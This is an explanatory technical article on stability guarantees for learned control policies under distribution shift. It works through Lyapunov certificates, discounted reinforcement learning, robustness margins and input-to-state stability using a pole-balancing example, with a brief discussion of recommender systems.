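# Stability guarantees for learned policies under distribution shift

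## What does it mean for a learned policy to stay stable when its environment changes?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action. In a robot, the action is a set of motor commands; on a video or shopping site, it may be the order in which items appear on a user's screen. A learned policy is one that an algorithm has fitted to data, rather than one an engineer has written by hand. A system is stable if it stays near a resting condition when it starts near it; stronger versions of stability also require the system to return to that condition. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the mathematics of stability in an 1892 thesis, and engineers widely adopted it during the Cold War, when it proved useful for aerospace guidance. Stability is harder to establish for learned policies, because fitting a policy to data rarely provides a guarantee and because the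 environment in which the policy runs usually differs somewhat from the one its data came from.

### A system that doubles

The state of a system is the list of numbers which, together with the action, determines what happens next. In their tutorial, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this as x_next = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the action and w whatever disturbance comes from outside. Drop the disturbance, make the state a single number, and a very small example is

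x_next = 2x + u.

Here x can represent the tilt of a pole balanced on end. Without control (u = 0), the tilt doubles at each step. The policy u = −1.5x pushes against the tilt in proportion to it, which gives x_next = 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x, so the tilt halves at each step.

| Step | x without control | x under u = −1.5x | x² under u = −1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
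| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.0156 |

The closed loop is the combined system in which actions change the state and the new state determines the next action. An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop stays in once there. Here, the equilibrium is x = 0, where the pole is upright.

Stability is a property of the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together, so a policy that stabilizes one environment can destabilize another. For example, the system x_next = 0.4x + u settles to zero without control, but applying the policy u = −1.5x gives x_next = −1.1x, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude.

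### Stability in symbols

An equilibrium is stable if the state can be kept as close to it as anyone likes by starting close enough. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the standard form for an equilibrium at 0: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and δ can be chosen so that x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ whenever ‖x(0)‖ < δ.

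In the running example, the weaker policy u = −x turns the loop into x_next = x, which is stable (choose δ = ε) but not asymptotically stable, because a tilt of 0.1 remains 0.1 forever. In general, a scalar loop x_next = ax is stable when |a| ≤ 1 and asymptotically stable when |a| < 1, so a policy u = −kx brings this pole upright exactly when k is strictly between 1 and 3.

Both definitions are local. They apply only to starting states close enough to the equilibrium, and "close enough" may mean a tiny distance. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) defines the region of attraction as the set of starting states x₀ from which the trajectory converges to the equilibrium, or {x₀ : lim x_t = 0}. For x_next = 0.5x, this is the whole number line. Now suppose the motor cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. From x = 0.9, the policy's output is −1.35 but the motor applies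 only −1, and the tilt goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, and on toward zero. From x = 1.1, the tilt goes 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, and the pole falls. At exactly x = 1, the push cancels the doubling, so 1 is also an equilibrium, as is −1, but both are unstable. The region of attraction has therefore shrunk to the interval between −1 and 1, excluding the endpoints.

### What a Lyapunov function does

Checking the definitions directly would mean following every trajectory forever. Lyapunov's way round this was to look for a function V of the state that behaves like stored energy. V must be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it must decrease as the closed loop runs:

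V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0, and V(x_next) − V(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

If a continuous V satisfies these conditions on a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. (With "≤ 0" in the last condition the theorem still yields plain stability, and Bof and colleagues use the name Lyapunov function for that weaker case too.)

For the running example V(x) = x² will do. It is zero only at zero, and under u = −1.5x

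V(x_next) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x² = 0.25 V(x),

so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, as the last column of the table shows.

A falling V keeps the state near the equilibrium and makes it converge there. Since V cannot rise, a trajectory that starts in a sublevel set, the set of states where V is at most c, stays in it. For V = x², this set is an interval around zero, and a small c gives a short interval. Trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium therefore stay close to it, which is stability. For convergence, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it must level off at some value. If that value were above zero, the trajectory would stay some distance from the equilibrium forever. But over a closed and bounded band of such states, a continuous V drops by at least some fixed amount per step, so it would eventually fall below the value at which it levelled off. That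 value must therefore be zero.

The method is useful because the inequality only has to be checked for one step from each state, not over a whole trajectory. A function whose inequalities prove something about the closed loop in this way is called a certificate. A certificate can also mark out the region where the system is stable. With the limited motor, x² still falls at every nonzero state between −1 and 1, though more slowly near the edge (from 0.81 to 0.64 at x = 0.9), and at x = 1 it stops falling. If a particular V fails the test, the system may still be stable, because some other V might succeed.

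### Rankings as actions

A recommender system is software that selects which items from a large catalogue to show each user. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design. A model learns a scoring function from logs of clicks, purchases and viewing times. This function predicts the value of showing a given item to a given user in a given context, such as a time of day or a type of device. The system scores a large set of candidates and displays the best of them in descending order of score. The ranking policy is the map from user and context to that ordered list, and the list is the action.

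The state is much less obvious for a recommender system than for a pole. De Pasquale and colleagues assign internal states to the users, the recommender, and the creators who supply the content. A user's next state depends on their current state and on what the system recommended, and similar equations hold for the recommender and creators. In the simplest version, a user's state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the strength of their interest in a topic. The recommender's state would include its model's parameters and probably the logs it will train on next.

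For a recommender system, an equilibrium would be a combination of user tastes, model and catalogue that further recommendations don't change. The idea is coherent but hard to apply, because a platform has to infer tastes from clicks and viewing times, whereas a sensor can measure the tilt of a pole directly. Someone also has to choose how to measure the distance between two states of a user, and there is no obvious unit.

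### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the states, dynamics or responses a policy encounters in deployment and those in its training data. Three rather different events fit this definition.

The environment may change by itself. In the running example, the factor 2 might become 2.6, and then the policy that used to halve the tilt multiplies it by 1.1. For robots, *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied physical changes that a camera cannot see, such as a hidden payload, a weakened joint, or an object 100 times heavier than it looks. In one simulated case, a robot carries a box of cream cheese towards a basket under an unseen load of 35 newtons, sends the same commands it would have sent without the load, and falls short. Across eleven such changes, five policies that received no further training succeeded 27.8% of the time on average.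 Correcting only the commands, without changing the plans, raised this to 62.9%, so in many of the failures the plan was right but, after the physical change, the robot's commands no longer carried it out.

The environment can also change partway through a task. The benchmark *LIBERO-MAX* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) runs each simulated task twice with identical opening actions, then alters the scene in only one of the runs, for instance by moving the target or the camera. This change lowered the success rates of fourteen robot policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Success rates don't measure stability, but these drops give an idea of how much current policies depend on conditions staying the same.

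Seasonal change is the simplest example for a ranking policy. If a shop fits its policy to summer purchases, the policy will still promote sandals in November. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, call such shifts exogenous and list seasons, markets and policy changes among the causes. Such change is usually called drift when it continues over time.

A policy may also reach states missing from its training data even when the environment does not change. If the data for the pole cover only tilts between −1 and 1, they do not determine what the fitted policy does at x = 3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot policy that is trained to imitate demonstrations and grasps an object slightly out of alignment. The demonstrators never held the object that way, so the next camera image is unlike anything in the data, and the policy's next action is a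 guess. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how such errors compound, each one pushing the robot further from the states that the expert visited. A low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success in the closed loop.

The counterpart in ranking is exposure bias. Users can only click on what they are shown, so a missing click may mean that an item was uninteresting or that it was never shown. When a new ranking policy promotes items that the previous policy ranked low, the logs contain almost no data on how users respond to them. Researchers differ on whether to call this distribution shift. Schoellig and colleagues apply the term to policies learned from a fixed dataset. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for cases where some mechanism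 that generates the data has changed, and treats poor coverage as a separate problem.

Finally, the environment may react to the policy. An autonomous car that merges by nudging into a lane relies on the driver behind to yield. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that drivers yield the first few times and then adapt, for example by accelerating to shut the car out. In their user studies, one with 11 people and a drone and one with 20 people in a driving simulator, robots using existing methods influenced people early on, but people later learned to avoid or ignore them. The samples are small, and there is even less evidence from real roads. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), datasets that follow drivers as automated cars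 become more common do not yet exist at scale.

Even reactions that aren't hostile can change a policy's environment. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes a hypothetical kitchen robot that takes over the toast and hash browns. Its owner then uses the free time to make an omelette, a goal absent from the recorded data. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creators on a content platform notice which formats the ranking rewards and make more of them. The policy therefore partly shapes the catalogue it ranks next year.

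In practice, the causes of distribution shift mix. Lee and Zrnic model the data a platform collects as a weighted average of two distributions, one that responds to the deployed model and one that changes for outside reasons. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because a defence against one may not help against another. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds and changed one component at a time, and found that the algorithms' ranking depended on which component had changed.

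### Stability, safety and performance

A stable closed loop can still perform poorly. The policy u = −1.01x gives x_next = 0.99x, so the pole's equilibrium is asymptotically stable, but the policy takes 69 steps to halve a tilt, while u = −1.5x takes one.

A high reward does not imply stability. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, typically maximises a sum of rewards in which each later step counts for less by a fixed discount factor. Suppose the penalty at each step is x² and the discount factor is 0.2. Starting from x = 1 with no control, the total penalty is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, even though the pole's tilt grows without limit. If pushing is also penalised heavily enough, the best-scoring policy does almost nothing. Discount factors that low are rare, and with one close to 1 the optimal policy for this system does stabilise the pole, but that stability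 depends on the chosen discount factor and penalties. In a table of what each family of methods guarantees about the closed loop, Schoellig and colleagues enter "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the dynamics.

Safety requires the state to satisfy its constraints at every step, whereas asymptotic stability concerns where the state ends up. Under the policy u = −2.5x, the loop is x_next = −0.5x, so the tilt converges to zero. But a tilt of 0.8 becomes −0.4 on the next step, and if there is a wall at −0.1, the pole hits it. Under u = −x, the pole never moves, so a pole that starts on the safe side of the wall stays there, but its tilt doesn't converge to zero.

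Safety requires a forward invariant set that lies entirely within the constraints. A set is forward invariant if the closed loop never leaves it after starting inside it. An allowed present state is not enough, because a later violation is unavoidable from some allowed states. Lyapunov functions help here too, since their sublevel sets are forward invariant. For u = −2.5x, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is forward invariant and within the constraints, so a pole that starts inside it never goes through the wall.

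An equilibrium can be stable but undesirable, like a pole lying on the floor when the goal is to balance it upright. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a platform whose two user groups start almost equal in size, and it settles into a stable state with one group reduced to a small fraction. Similarly, Lee and Zrnic point out that when a platform retrains on its own data, the model that retraining leaves unchanged is in general not the model with the lowest loss.

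## How is a Lyapunov function found for a policy that was learned?

For the pole under u = −1.5x, V(x) = x² was an easy guess. Guessing rarely works when the policy is a neural network and the system is nonlinear. Gill and Constantiescu (2025) point out in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* that no systematic method exists for that case. Researchers instead pick a flexible family of functions and search it for one that satisfies the inequalities. The result depends heavily on where the search starts and how strict the inequalities are.

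### The direct method on a sublevel set

The test with V described earlier is known as Lyapunov's direct method. For a learned policy it usually takes a local form. Let S be the set of states where V(x) ≤ ρ, for some chosen ρ, and suppose that S is bounded and that V and the closed loop are continuous. If V(0) = 0 and

V(x) > 0 and V(x_next) < V(x) for every nonzero x in S,

then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and all of S lies inside the region of attraction.

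The earlier argument also applies here. Each step that starts in S also ends in S, where the inequality holds, so V keeps decreasing and converges to zero.

Because S is a sublevel set of V, a state in S stays in S when V falls. This may not hold for a region of another shape. Suppose V(a, b) = a² + b² falls at every state in the box |a| ≤ 1, |b| ≤ 10, and the loop moves the state from (0, 9) to (8, 0). V has dropped from 81 to 64, but the state is now outside the box, where V may rise.

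A stronger inequality also gives a speed. If V(x_next) ≤ (1 − λ)V(x), and V lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖², then

‖x_k‖ ≤ √(c₂/c₁) (1 − λ)^(k/2) ‖x₀‖.

This is exponential stability. For the pole, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and λ = 0.75, so the bound is 0.5^k, exactly the rate at which the tilt shrinks.

### The value function as a first guess

Reinforcement learning already produces a function with roughly the right shape. The value function of a policy is the total discounted cost of following it from x:

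J(x) = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …

Here ℓ is the stage cost, the penalty at one step, and γ is the discount factor. If ℓ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so is J. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate J, so they provide a candidate Lyapunov function without extra training.

Without discounting, J(x) = ℓ(x, u) + J(x_next), and J falls at each step by exactly the cost just paid. With discounting, J(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γJ(x_next), which rearranges to

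J(x_next) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x, u)] / γ.

With a discount factor γ, J falls only where the current cost exceeds (1 − γ)J(x). If the current cost is low and future costs are high, J rises because the high-cost steps are now closer and discounted less.

De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, describe the same fault differently for linear systems with quadratic costs. The optimal J is a Lyapunov function for a scaled system, in which the next state is multiplied by √γ at every step, but not necessarily for the original system. With γ = 0.25, an unstable loop that multiplies the state by 1.9 at each step becomes a stable one that multiplies it by 0.95.

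### The pole with a discount factor

The pole, x_next = 2x + u, with stage cost x² + u², is a standard example that goes back to Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The optimal value function has the form J(x) = Px², and substituting this into the equation for J gives

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0.

The optimal policy is u = −2γP x/(1 + γP), so the closed loop is x_next = 2x/(1 + γP). It is asymptotically stable exactly when γP > 1. Setting P = 1/γ in the quadratic gives the borderline value, γ = 1/3.

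| Discount factor | Optimal policy | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | u = −0.62x | x_next = 1.38x |
| 1/3 | u = −x | x_next = x |
| 0.5 | u = −1.28x | x_next = 0.72x |
| 0.9 | u = −1.58x | x_next = 0.42x |
| 1 | u = −1.62x | x_next = 0.38x |

At 0.2 the policy is optimal and the pole falls over.

With one state variable and a known loop, we can see this without a certificate. For a learned policy the loop has no such formula, so a proof has to work from bounds on J. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) uses the pole to measure how much is lost by relying on bounds. It applies a test from Postoyan and colleagues that adds a quadratic term to J and checks a set of matrix inequalities. The test proves stability only for γ above 0.809.

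That number can be recovered by hand. The undiscounted value function, 4.236x², is an upper bound on J for every γ, and the stage cost is at least x². The change in J over one step is therefore at most

−x² + ((1 − γ)/γ) · 4.236x²,

which is negative when γ > 0.809. The bound ignores the cost of the action and overstates J. Between 1/3 and 0.809 the policy is stable, and x² is a perfectly good Lyapunov function for it, but the test fails.

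In one dimension, every quadratic function falls when the loop is stable, so J is a Lyapunov function for any stable loop. With two state variables, J may not be one even when the loop is stable. De Brusse and colleagues give an example whose state shrinks slowly without any control. The discounted-optimal policy keeps it stable for γ below 0.02, destabilises it between 0.02 and 0.12, and stabilises it again above 0.12. J falls at every nonzero state only from γ = 0.97 upwards, so over most of the range of γ the loop is stable but J is not a Lyapunov function for it. Their looser test, which does not require J to fall, succeeds from γ = 0.30 upwards.

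The usual remedy is to raise γ, which always works for linear systems of this kind once γ is close enough to 1. But a designer may want to keep γ low because a small discount factor can let an algorithm learn from less data. De Brusse and colleagues also prove for linear systems that adding some quadratic term to a multiple of the value function J gives a Lyapunov function whenever the optimal loop is stable.

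### A decrease on average over several steps

Another remedy is to relax the inequality. Long and colleagues call V a generalised Lyapunov function if it is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and satisfies, for some number of steps M and non-negative weights σ₁, …, σ_M that average at least 1,

(1/M) [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀)

from every nonzero starting state x₀. The weights may depend on x₀. With M = 1 and a weight of 1 this is the ordinary condition. With a larger M, V may rise for a while provided that it falls enough soon afterwards.

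Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard (2022) proposed the condition in *Flexible-step Model Predictive Control based on Generalized Lyapunov Functions* for controllers that repeatedly plan a short sequence of actions. Among other uses, they apply it to systems with restricted directions of motion. For example, a car cannot slide sideways, so it may first have to drive away from a parking space to get into it.

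The weighted average of V over the next M states is less than V(x₀), so V must be lower than V(x₀) in at least one of those states. The same argument applies from that state, and repeating it gives a sequence of states along which V tends to zero. Consecutive states in this sequence are at most M steps apart, so V also tends to zero between them.

Stability also requires that the state not stray far between jumps. Fürnsinn and colleagues prove stability for strictly positive weights. Long and colleagues allow zero weights but assume that one step of the loop stretches distances by at most a factor of L, which limits how far the state strays to a factor of L^(M−1).

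The relaxed condition can hold for a V that fails the one-step condition. For example, consider a system with V = a² + b² in which each step sends (a, b) to (1.5b, 0.5a). Starting from (0, 1), V is 1, then 2.25, then 0.5625, so the one-step condition fails at the first step. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average of the next two values is 0.2 × 2.25 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.9, which is below the starting value of 1. The relaxed condition also holds from every other nonzero state.

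This system also has an ordinary Lyapunov function, W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x_next) = 1.2a² + 2.8b². Over one step, W changes by 0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂) − V(x₀), which the two-step condition makes negative. The same construction works for any M when the weights are fixed and average exactly 1. In that case the multi-step condition does not certify any additional systems, but it allows a simpler V, which is useful when an algorithm has to find V.

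The safety guarantee is weaker because a sublevel set of V is no longer necessarily forward invariant. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, V can rise to almost five times its current value on the next step, so a trajectory may leave the certified region before returning permanently. The set where W ≤ ρ is forward invariant, but it is smaller.

For the discounted pole, Long and colleagues report that using two steps, with weights 1.54 and 0.46, reduces the lowest discount factor at which stability can be proved from 0.809 to 0.623, and that this limit approaches 1/3 with longer horizons. The two-step figure needs some caution because the published matrix inequalities place no upper limit on one of the matrices. With weights 0 and 2, they would certify the pole as stable at a discount factor of 0.1, where its tilt grows by a factor of 1.73 per step. A sign error seems likely. Neither the convergence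 argument above nor the results for neural networks rely on those inequalities.

### Learning the correction

For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues replace the quadratic correction with a small neural network φ:

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖².

J is the critic that the reinforcement-learning algorithm has already trained, and β is a small positive constant. V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere whatever the networks compute, so training only has to produce the decrease. A second network outputs the weights σ. The training loss is positive wherever the weighted average exceeds 0.98V(x), and zero elsewhere.

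They tried this on a pendulum whose motor can exert a torque of 2 against a gravitational torque of up to 10. The policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth to gather momentum, and it is hard to find a V that falls at every step of such a motion. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 test states for each of three learned policies. For a pole on a moving cart, with M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 test states for each of two policies. Only sampled states were tested, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof. They also left out a small ball around the upright position, because learned policies often settle near the equilibrium rather than on it.

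To obtain proofs, they trained new policies together with their certificates, using very small policy networks and fixed weights. They then ran a program that checks the inequality over a whole region. The table gives the volume of the region the program certified.

| System | State variables | Volume, M = 1 | Volume, M = 3 | Share of the domain searched, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 89.6 | 16% |
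| Path tracking by a ground vehicle | 2 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103 | 114 | 4% |

The region more than doubled for the pendulum and grew by about a tenth for the other two. The pendulum's region already had a volume of 76.7 with two steps, so most of its gain came from the first extra step. Larger M also made the checks slower, and Long and colleagues chose M by trial. The volumes don't measure how much of the true region of attraction each certificate captures. They also belong to policies trained to be certifiable, so they are not proofs about the larger policies that reinforcement learning usually produces. Long and colleagues had not applied the method to humanoids or robot hands.

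### Choosing a cost that makes the value function fall

If the designer is free to choose the stage cost, the trouble with discounting can be avoided from the start. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a control Lyapunov function, which is a V that some available action can always reduce. They then build the cost from it:

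ℓ(x, u) = βV(x) + ρ max(0, V(x_next) − (1 − λ)V(x)).

The first term penalizes being away from the equilibrium, and the second penalizes reducing V more slowly than the target rate λ. The weights β and ρ are both positive. No term penalizes the action itself.

The pole example shows why this works even with γ = 0.2. Let V = x², β = 1 and λ = 0.75. The policy u = −1.5x meets the target rate, so the second term of its cost is always zero, and its total cost is x²(1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + …) = x²/0.95. The optimal total cost J(x) can't be higher, so J(x) ≤ x²/0.95. The present cost ℓ is at least x², and therefore at least 0.95J(x). Since J(x) = ℓ + 0.2J(x_next), it follows that 0.2J(x_next) ≤ 0.05J(x), and so J(x_next) ≤ 0.25J(x). J therefore falls to a quarter or less of its value at each step under the optimal policy, although with the cost x² + u² the pole fell at this same discount factor.

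Olkin and colleagues prove this for any discount factor between 0 and 1, and use such rewards to train a simulated humanoid to walk. The theorem assumes that V is given in advance and that training finds the exact optimum, which it generally doesn't. In practice, they also penalize large actions during training. A heavy enough penalty would bring back the original problem, because with a low discount factor the optimal policy would again be to do almost nothing.

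### Lyapunov terms during training

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) restricts the learner to switching among controllers that an engineer has designed so that every permitted action either lowers a Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount Δ or reaches a goal set directly. L is positive outside the goal set, so the system gets there from a starting state x₀ within L(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up.

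Suppose the learner controlling the pole chooses at each step between u = −1.5x and u = −1.8x, and the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1. The function L(x) = log₂(10|x|) is positive outside the goal and drops by at least 1 per step. From x = 1 it starts at 3.32, so the pole reaches the goal within four steps whichever actions the learner picks. The guarantee therefore covers exploration and bad early policies. But the engineer has to find L by hand, and the restriction may exclude better actions.

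Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the name but changed what the function proves. They consider a second cost d(x), for instance 1 whenever a robot enters a forbidden area, and a budget d₀ for its expected total over an episode. Their L is zero when the episode ends, is at most d₀ at the start, and satisfies

d(x) + E[L(x_next)] ≤ L(x)

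at every step, where E denotes the average over random outcomes. Adding these inequalities along an episode shows that the expected total of d is at most L(x₀), and so at most d₀.

The construction of L starts from a baseline policy that already stays within the budget, and spreads the unused part of the budget over the episode. If the budget is 5, the baseline uses 3, and an episode lasts 100 steps on average, then each step gets an extra 0.02. The new policy may deviate from the baseline as long as the inequality holds.

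This bounds an average cost but does not prove convergence. The setup has no equilibrium, L does not have to decrease at steps where d is zero, and individual episodes may exceed the budget. Schoellig and colleagues accordingly classify constraints on expected cost as a relaxed form of safety.

More recent methods learn L during training. Earlier versions wasted data because they could use only transitions from the current policy. A transition recorded under an old policy shows where the old action led, which may be little help in predicting where the new action would lead. Gill and Constantiescu address this by letting L depend on both state and action. They compare L(x, u) for the recorded pair with L(x_next, π(x_next)), where π is the current policy. The loss penalises negative values of L, a nonzero value at the goal, and any decrease slower than a chosen rate μ. The policy is also penalised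 for actions that fail to lower L fast enough.

On a standard simulated pendulum task, run with ten random seeds, their version of soft actor-critic (a common algorithm that reuses old data) reached the highest reward in the fewest steps of the five methods compared. On a simulated quadrotor, a second version learned faster than an earlier Lyapunov-based method and reached a similar reward.

However, training L to meet the Lyapunov conditions does not prove that it meets them. The learned L still rose at a few states along the simulated pendulum trajectories. The loss also cannot reach zero everywhere, because L cannot decrease further at the goal. Gill and Constantiescu propose checking stability with the same loss without μ, but a function equal to zero everywhere would also have zero loss, so zero loss does not establish stability. It would also be necessary to check that L is strictly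 positive and strictly decreasing away from the goal. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that the work "currently lacks theoretical support".

*MSACL* (2025) combines old data with a multi-step loss computed over short windows of consecutive transitions. It also points out that early in training, the recorded sequences often fail to meet the method's exponential decay condition, which makes a Lyapunov function fitted to them unreliable.

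Ordinary training may already push policies towards stability without these additions. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) shows that the update in REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, matches a Lyapunov-based update, up to scale, if the stage cost serves as the Lyapunov function. This match may help to explain why policies trained without a certificate often stabilise simple systems. However, REINFORCE does not check the conditions under which the result is guaranteed to be stable.

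Turning an estimated decrease into a certificate requires bounding the errors in the estimate. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) gives such a theorem with two error terms, one for estimating the decrease from data and one for the policy acting on an estimated input rather than the exact one. The theorem applies to a policy that stays fixed throughout deployment, and does not establish stability while learning is still changing the policy and the candidate function. Perkins and Barto's scheme does cover that period, because every action available to their learner already lowers L.

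## How large a change can a stability certificate absorb?

A Lyapunov function V found for one environment often works in slightly different ones too, because V usually falls by more than the theorem requires. After a small change in the environment, V falls by less at each step, but it still falls. How large a change V can absorb depends on how much V falls and how steep V is.

### The margin

Let f̂(x) be the next state that a model predicts under the policy, and f(x) the next state that actually occurs. The difference e(x) = f(x) − f̂(x) is the model error. It includes mistakes in the model as well as any change in the environment since someone fitted the model. Suppose that V falls by at least m(x) in the model:

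V(f̂(x)) ≤ V(x) − m(x).

Suppose also that V is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Then V(f(x)) exceeds V(f̂(x)) by at most L‖e(x)‖, so

V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) − m(x) + L‖e(x)‖.

V therefore still decreases wherever ‖e(x)‖ < m(x)/L. If this inequality holds at every nonzero state of a sublevel set, the set remains inside the region of attraction after the change.

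For the pole under u = −1.5x, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function. It drops from |x| to 0.5|x| at each step, so m(x) = 0.5|x|. Since L = 1, the pole tolerates any error smaller than 0.5|x|. This limit is exact, because an error of 0.5x turns the loop into x_next = x. The robustness we can prove depends on the choice of V, and we can prove less with V(x) = x² for the same controller. For tilts between −1 and 1, x² falls by 0.75x² and has L = 2, which gives a limit of 0.375x². At x = 0.1 that is 0.00375, while the true limit is 0.05.

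The margin shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, because V cannot go below zero and so can fall by at most V(x), which approaches zero there. An error of constant size therefore exceeds the margin near the equilibrium. If a steady push adds 0.1 to the tilt at every step, the push is smaller than the margin of 0.25 at x = 0.5 but larger than the margin of 0.05 at x = 0.1. The tilt settles at 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. So with a constant error, the argument proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If the error shrinks in proportion to x, for example if it is at most 0.4|x|, the pole still converges to upright.

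Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, apply the margin argument to robot arms. A filter adjusts each torque command so that V falls at the required rate plus L times the largest model error. They state a theorem that V decays exponentially to zero. With a constant positive error bound, this can't hold all the way to zero, because V is flat at the equilibrium and no torque can satisfy the filter's condition there. The argument therefore supports convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium at best.

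The constants are also hard to estimate. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate L at up to about 600, so with a model error of 0.01, V would have to fall by an extra 6 per unit of time. They acknowledge that their values for L and the model error are only empirical, and that the guarantee lapses if the arm leaves the region where those values hold. Training also reduces the average squared error, whereas the theorem depends on the largest error anywhere in the region. In simulations of a two-joint arm with a variable payload, their method reduced tracking error by 41% under normal friction and 24% under aggressive friction. Those figures measure performance, not how large a change the certificate would survive.

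### Input-to-state stability

A more general way to state such results is to treat the model error as a disturbance w_k that enters at every step, together with any outside pushes. Schoellig and colleagues give the standard definition. The closed loop is input-to-state stable if, for every starting state and every bounded sequence of disturbances,

‖x_k‖ ≤ b(‖x₀‖, k) + g(w̄),

where w̄ is the size of the largest disturbance so far. The function b increases with the starting distance and fades to zero as k grows. The function g is continuous and increasing, with g(0) = 0. The effect of the starting state therefore wears off, and what remains depends only on the size of the disturbance. Without disturbances, the definition reduces to asymptotic stability.

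The Lyapunov form of the property is

V(x_{k+1}) − V(x_k) ≤ −c(‖x_k‖) + s(‖w_k‖),

where c and s are zero at zero and increasing, c grows without limit, and V lies between two functions of ‖x‖ of the same kind as c. V may rise when the state is small and the disturbance large, but it must fall once c(‖x_k‖) exceeds s(‖w_k‖). The margin argument is a case of this, with c as the margin and s as L times the size of the error.

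For the pole, x_next = 0.5x + w. With V = |x|, the inequality holds with c(r) = 0.5r and s(r) = r. Each disturbance loses half its effect at every later step, so

|x_k| ≤ 0.5^k |x₀| + (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) w̄ ≤ 0.5^k |x₀| + 2w̄.

Disturbances of size at most w̄ therefore leave the tilt within 2w̄ in the long run, and a steady push of w̄ brings it to exactly 2w̄.

Because real motors have limited force, the property holds only for small enough disturbances. Suppose again that the motor cannot push harder than 1. A steady push of 0.2 topples a pole that starts beyond 0.8 on the same side, since 2 × 0.8 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.8. A steady push of more than 1/3 topples the pole even if it starts upright. The formula also doesn't apply to random disturbances with no upper limit, because they have no w̄.

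### How far the pole's coefficient can move

If the pole's coefficient changes from 2 to a, the policy u = −1.5x gives x_next = (a − 1.5)x. The loop is asymptotically stable when |a − 1.5| < 1, or for a between 0.5 and 2.5. The margin argument with V = |x| proves stability only for a between 1.5 and 2.5, because it uses the size of the error but not its direction. In fact, the coefficient can fall by almost 1.5 before the loop loses asymptotic stability, but it can rise by only almost 0.5.

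The same calculation shows how discounting affects robustness. The table compares the optimal policies for the cost x² + u² with the policy used so far. The last column gives the smallest share of its normal strength at which the motor still stabilises the pole, if the coefficient stays at 2.

| Policy | Closed loop | Long-run tilt for disturbances up to w | Stable coefficients | Weakest motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
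| u = −1.28x (optimal for discount factor 0.5) | 0.72x | 3.56w | 0.28 to 2.28 | 78% |
| u = −1.5x | 0.5x | 2w | 0.5 to 2.5 | 67% |
| u = −1.62x (optimal without discounting) | 0.38x | 1.62w | 0.62 to 2.62 | 62% |

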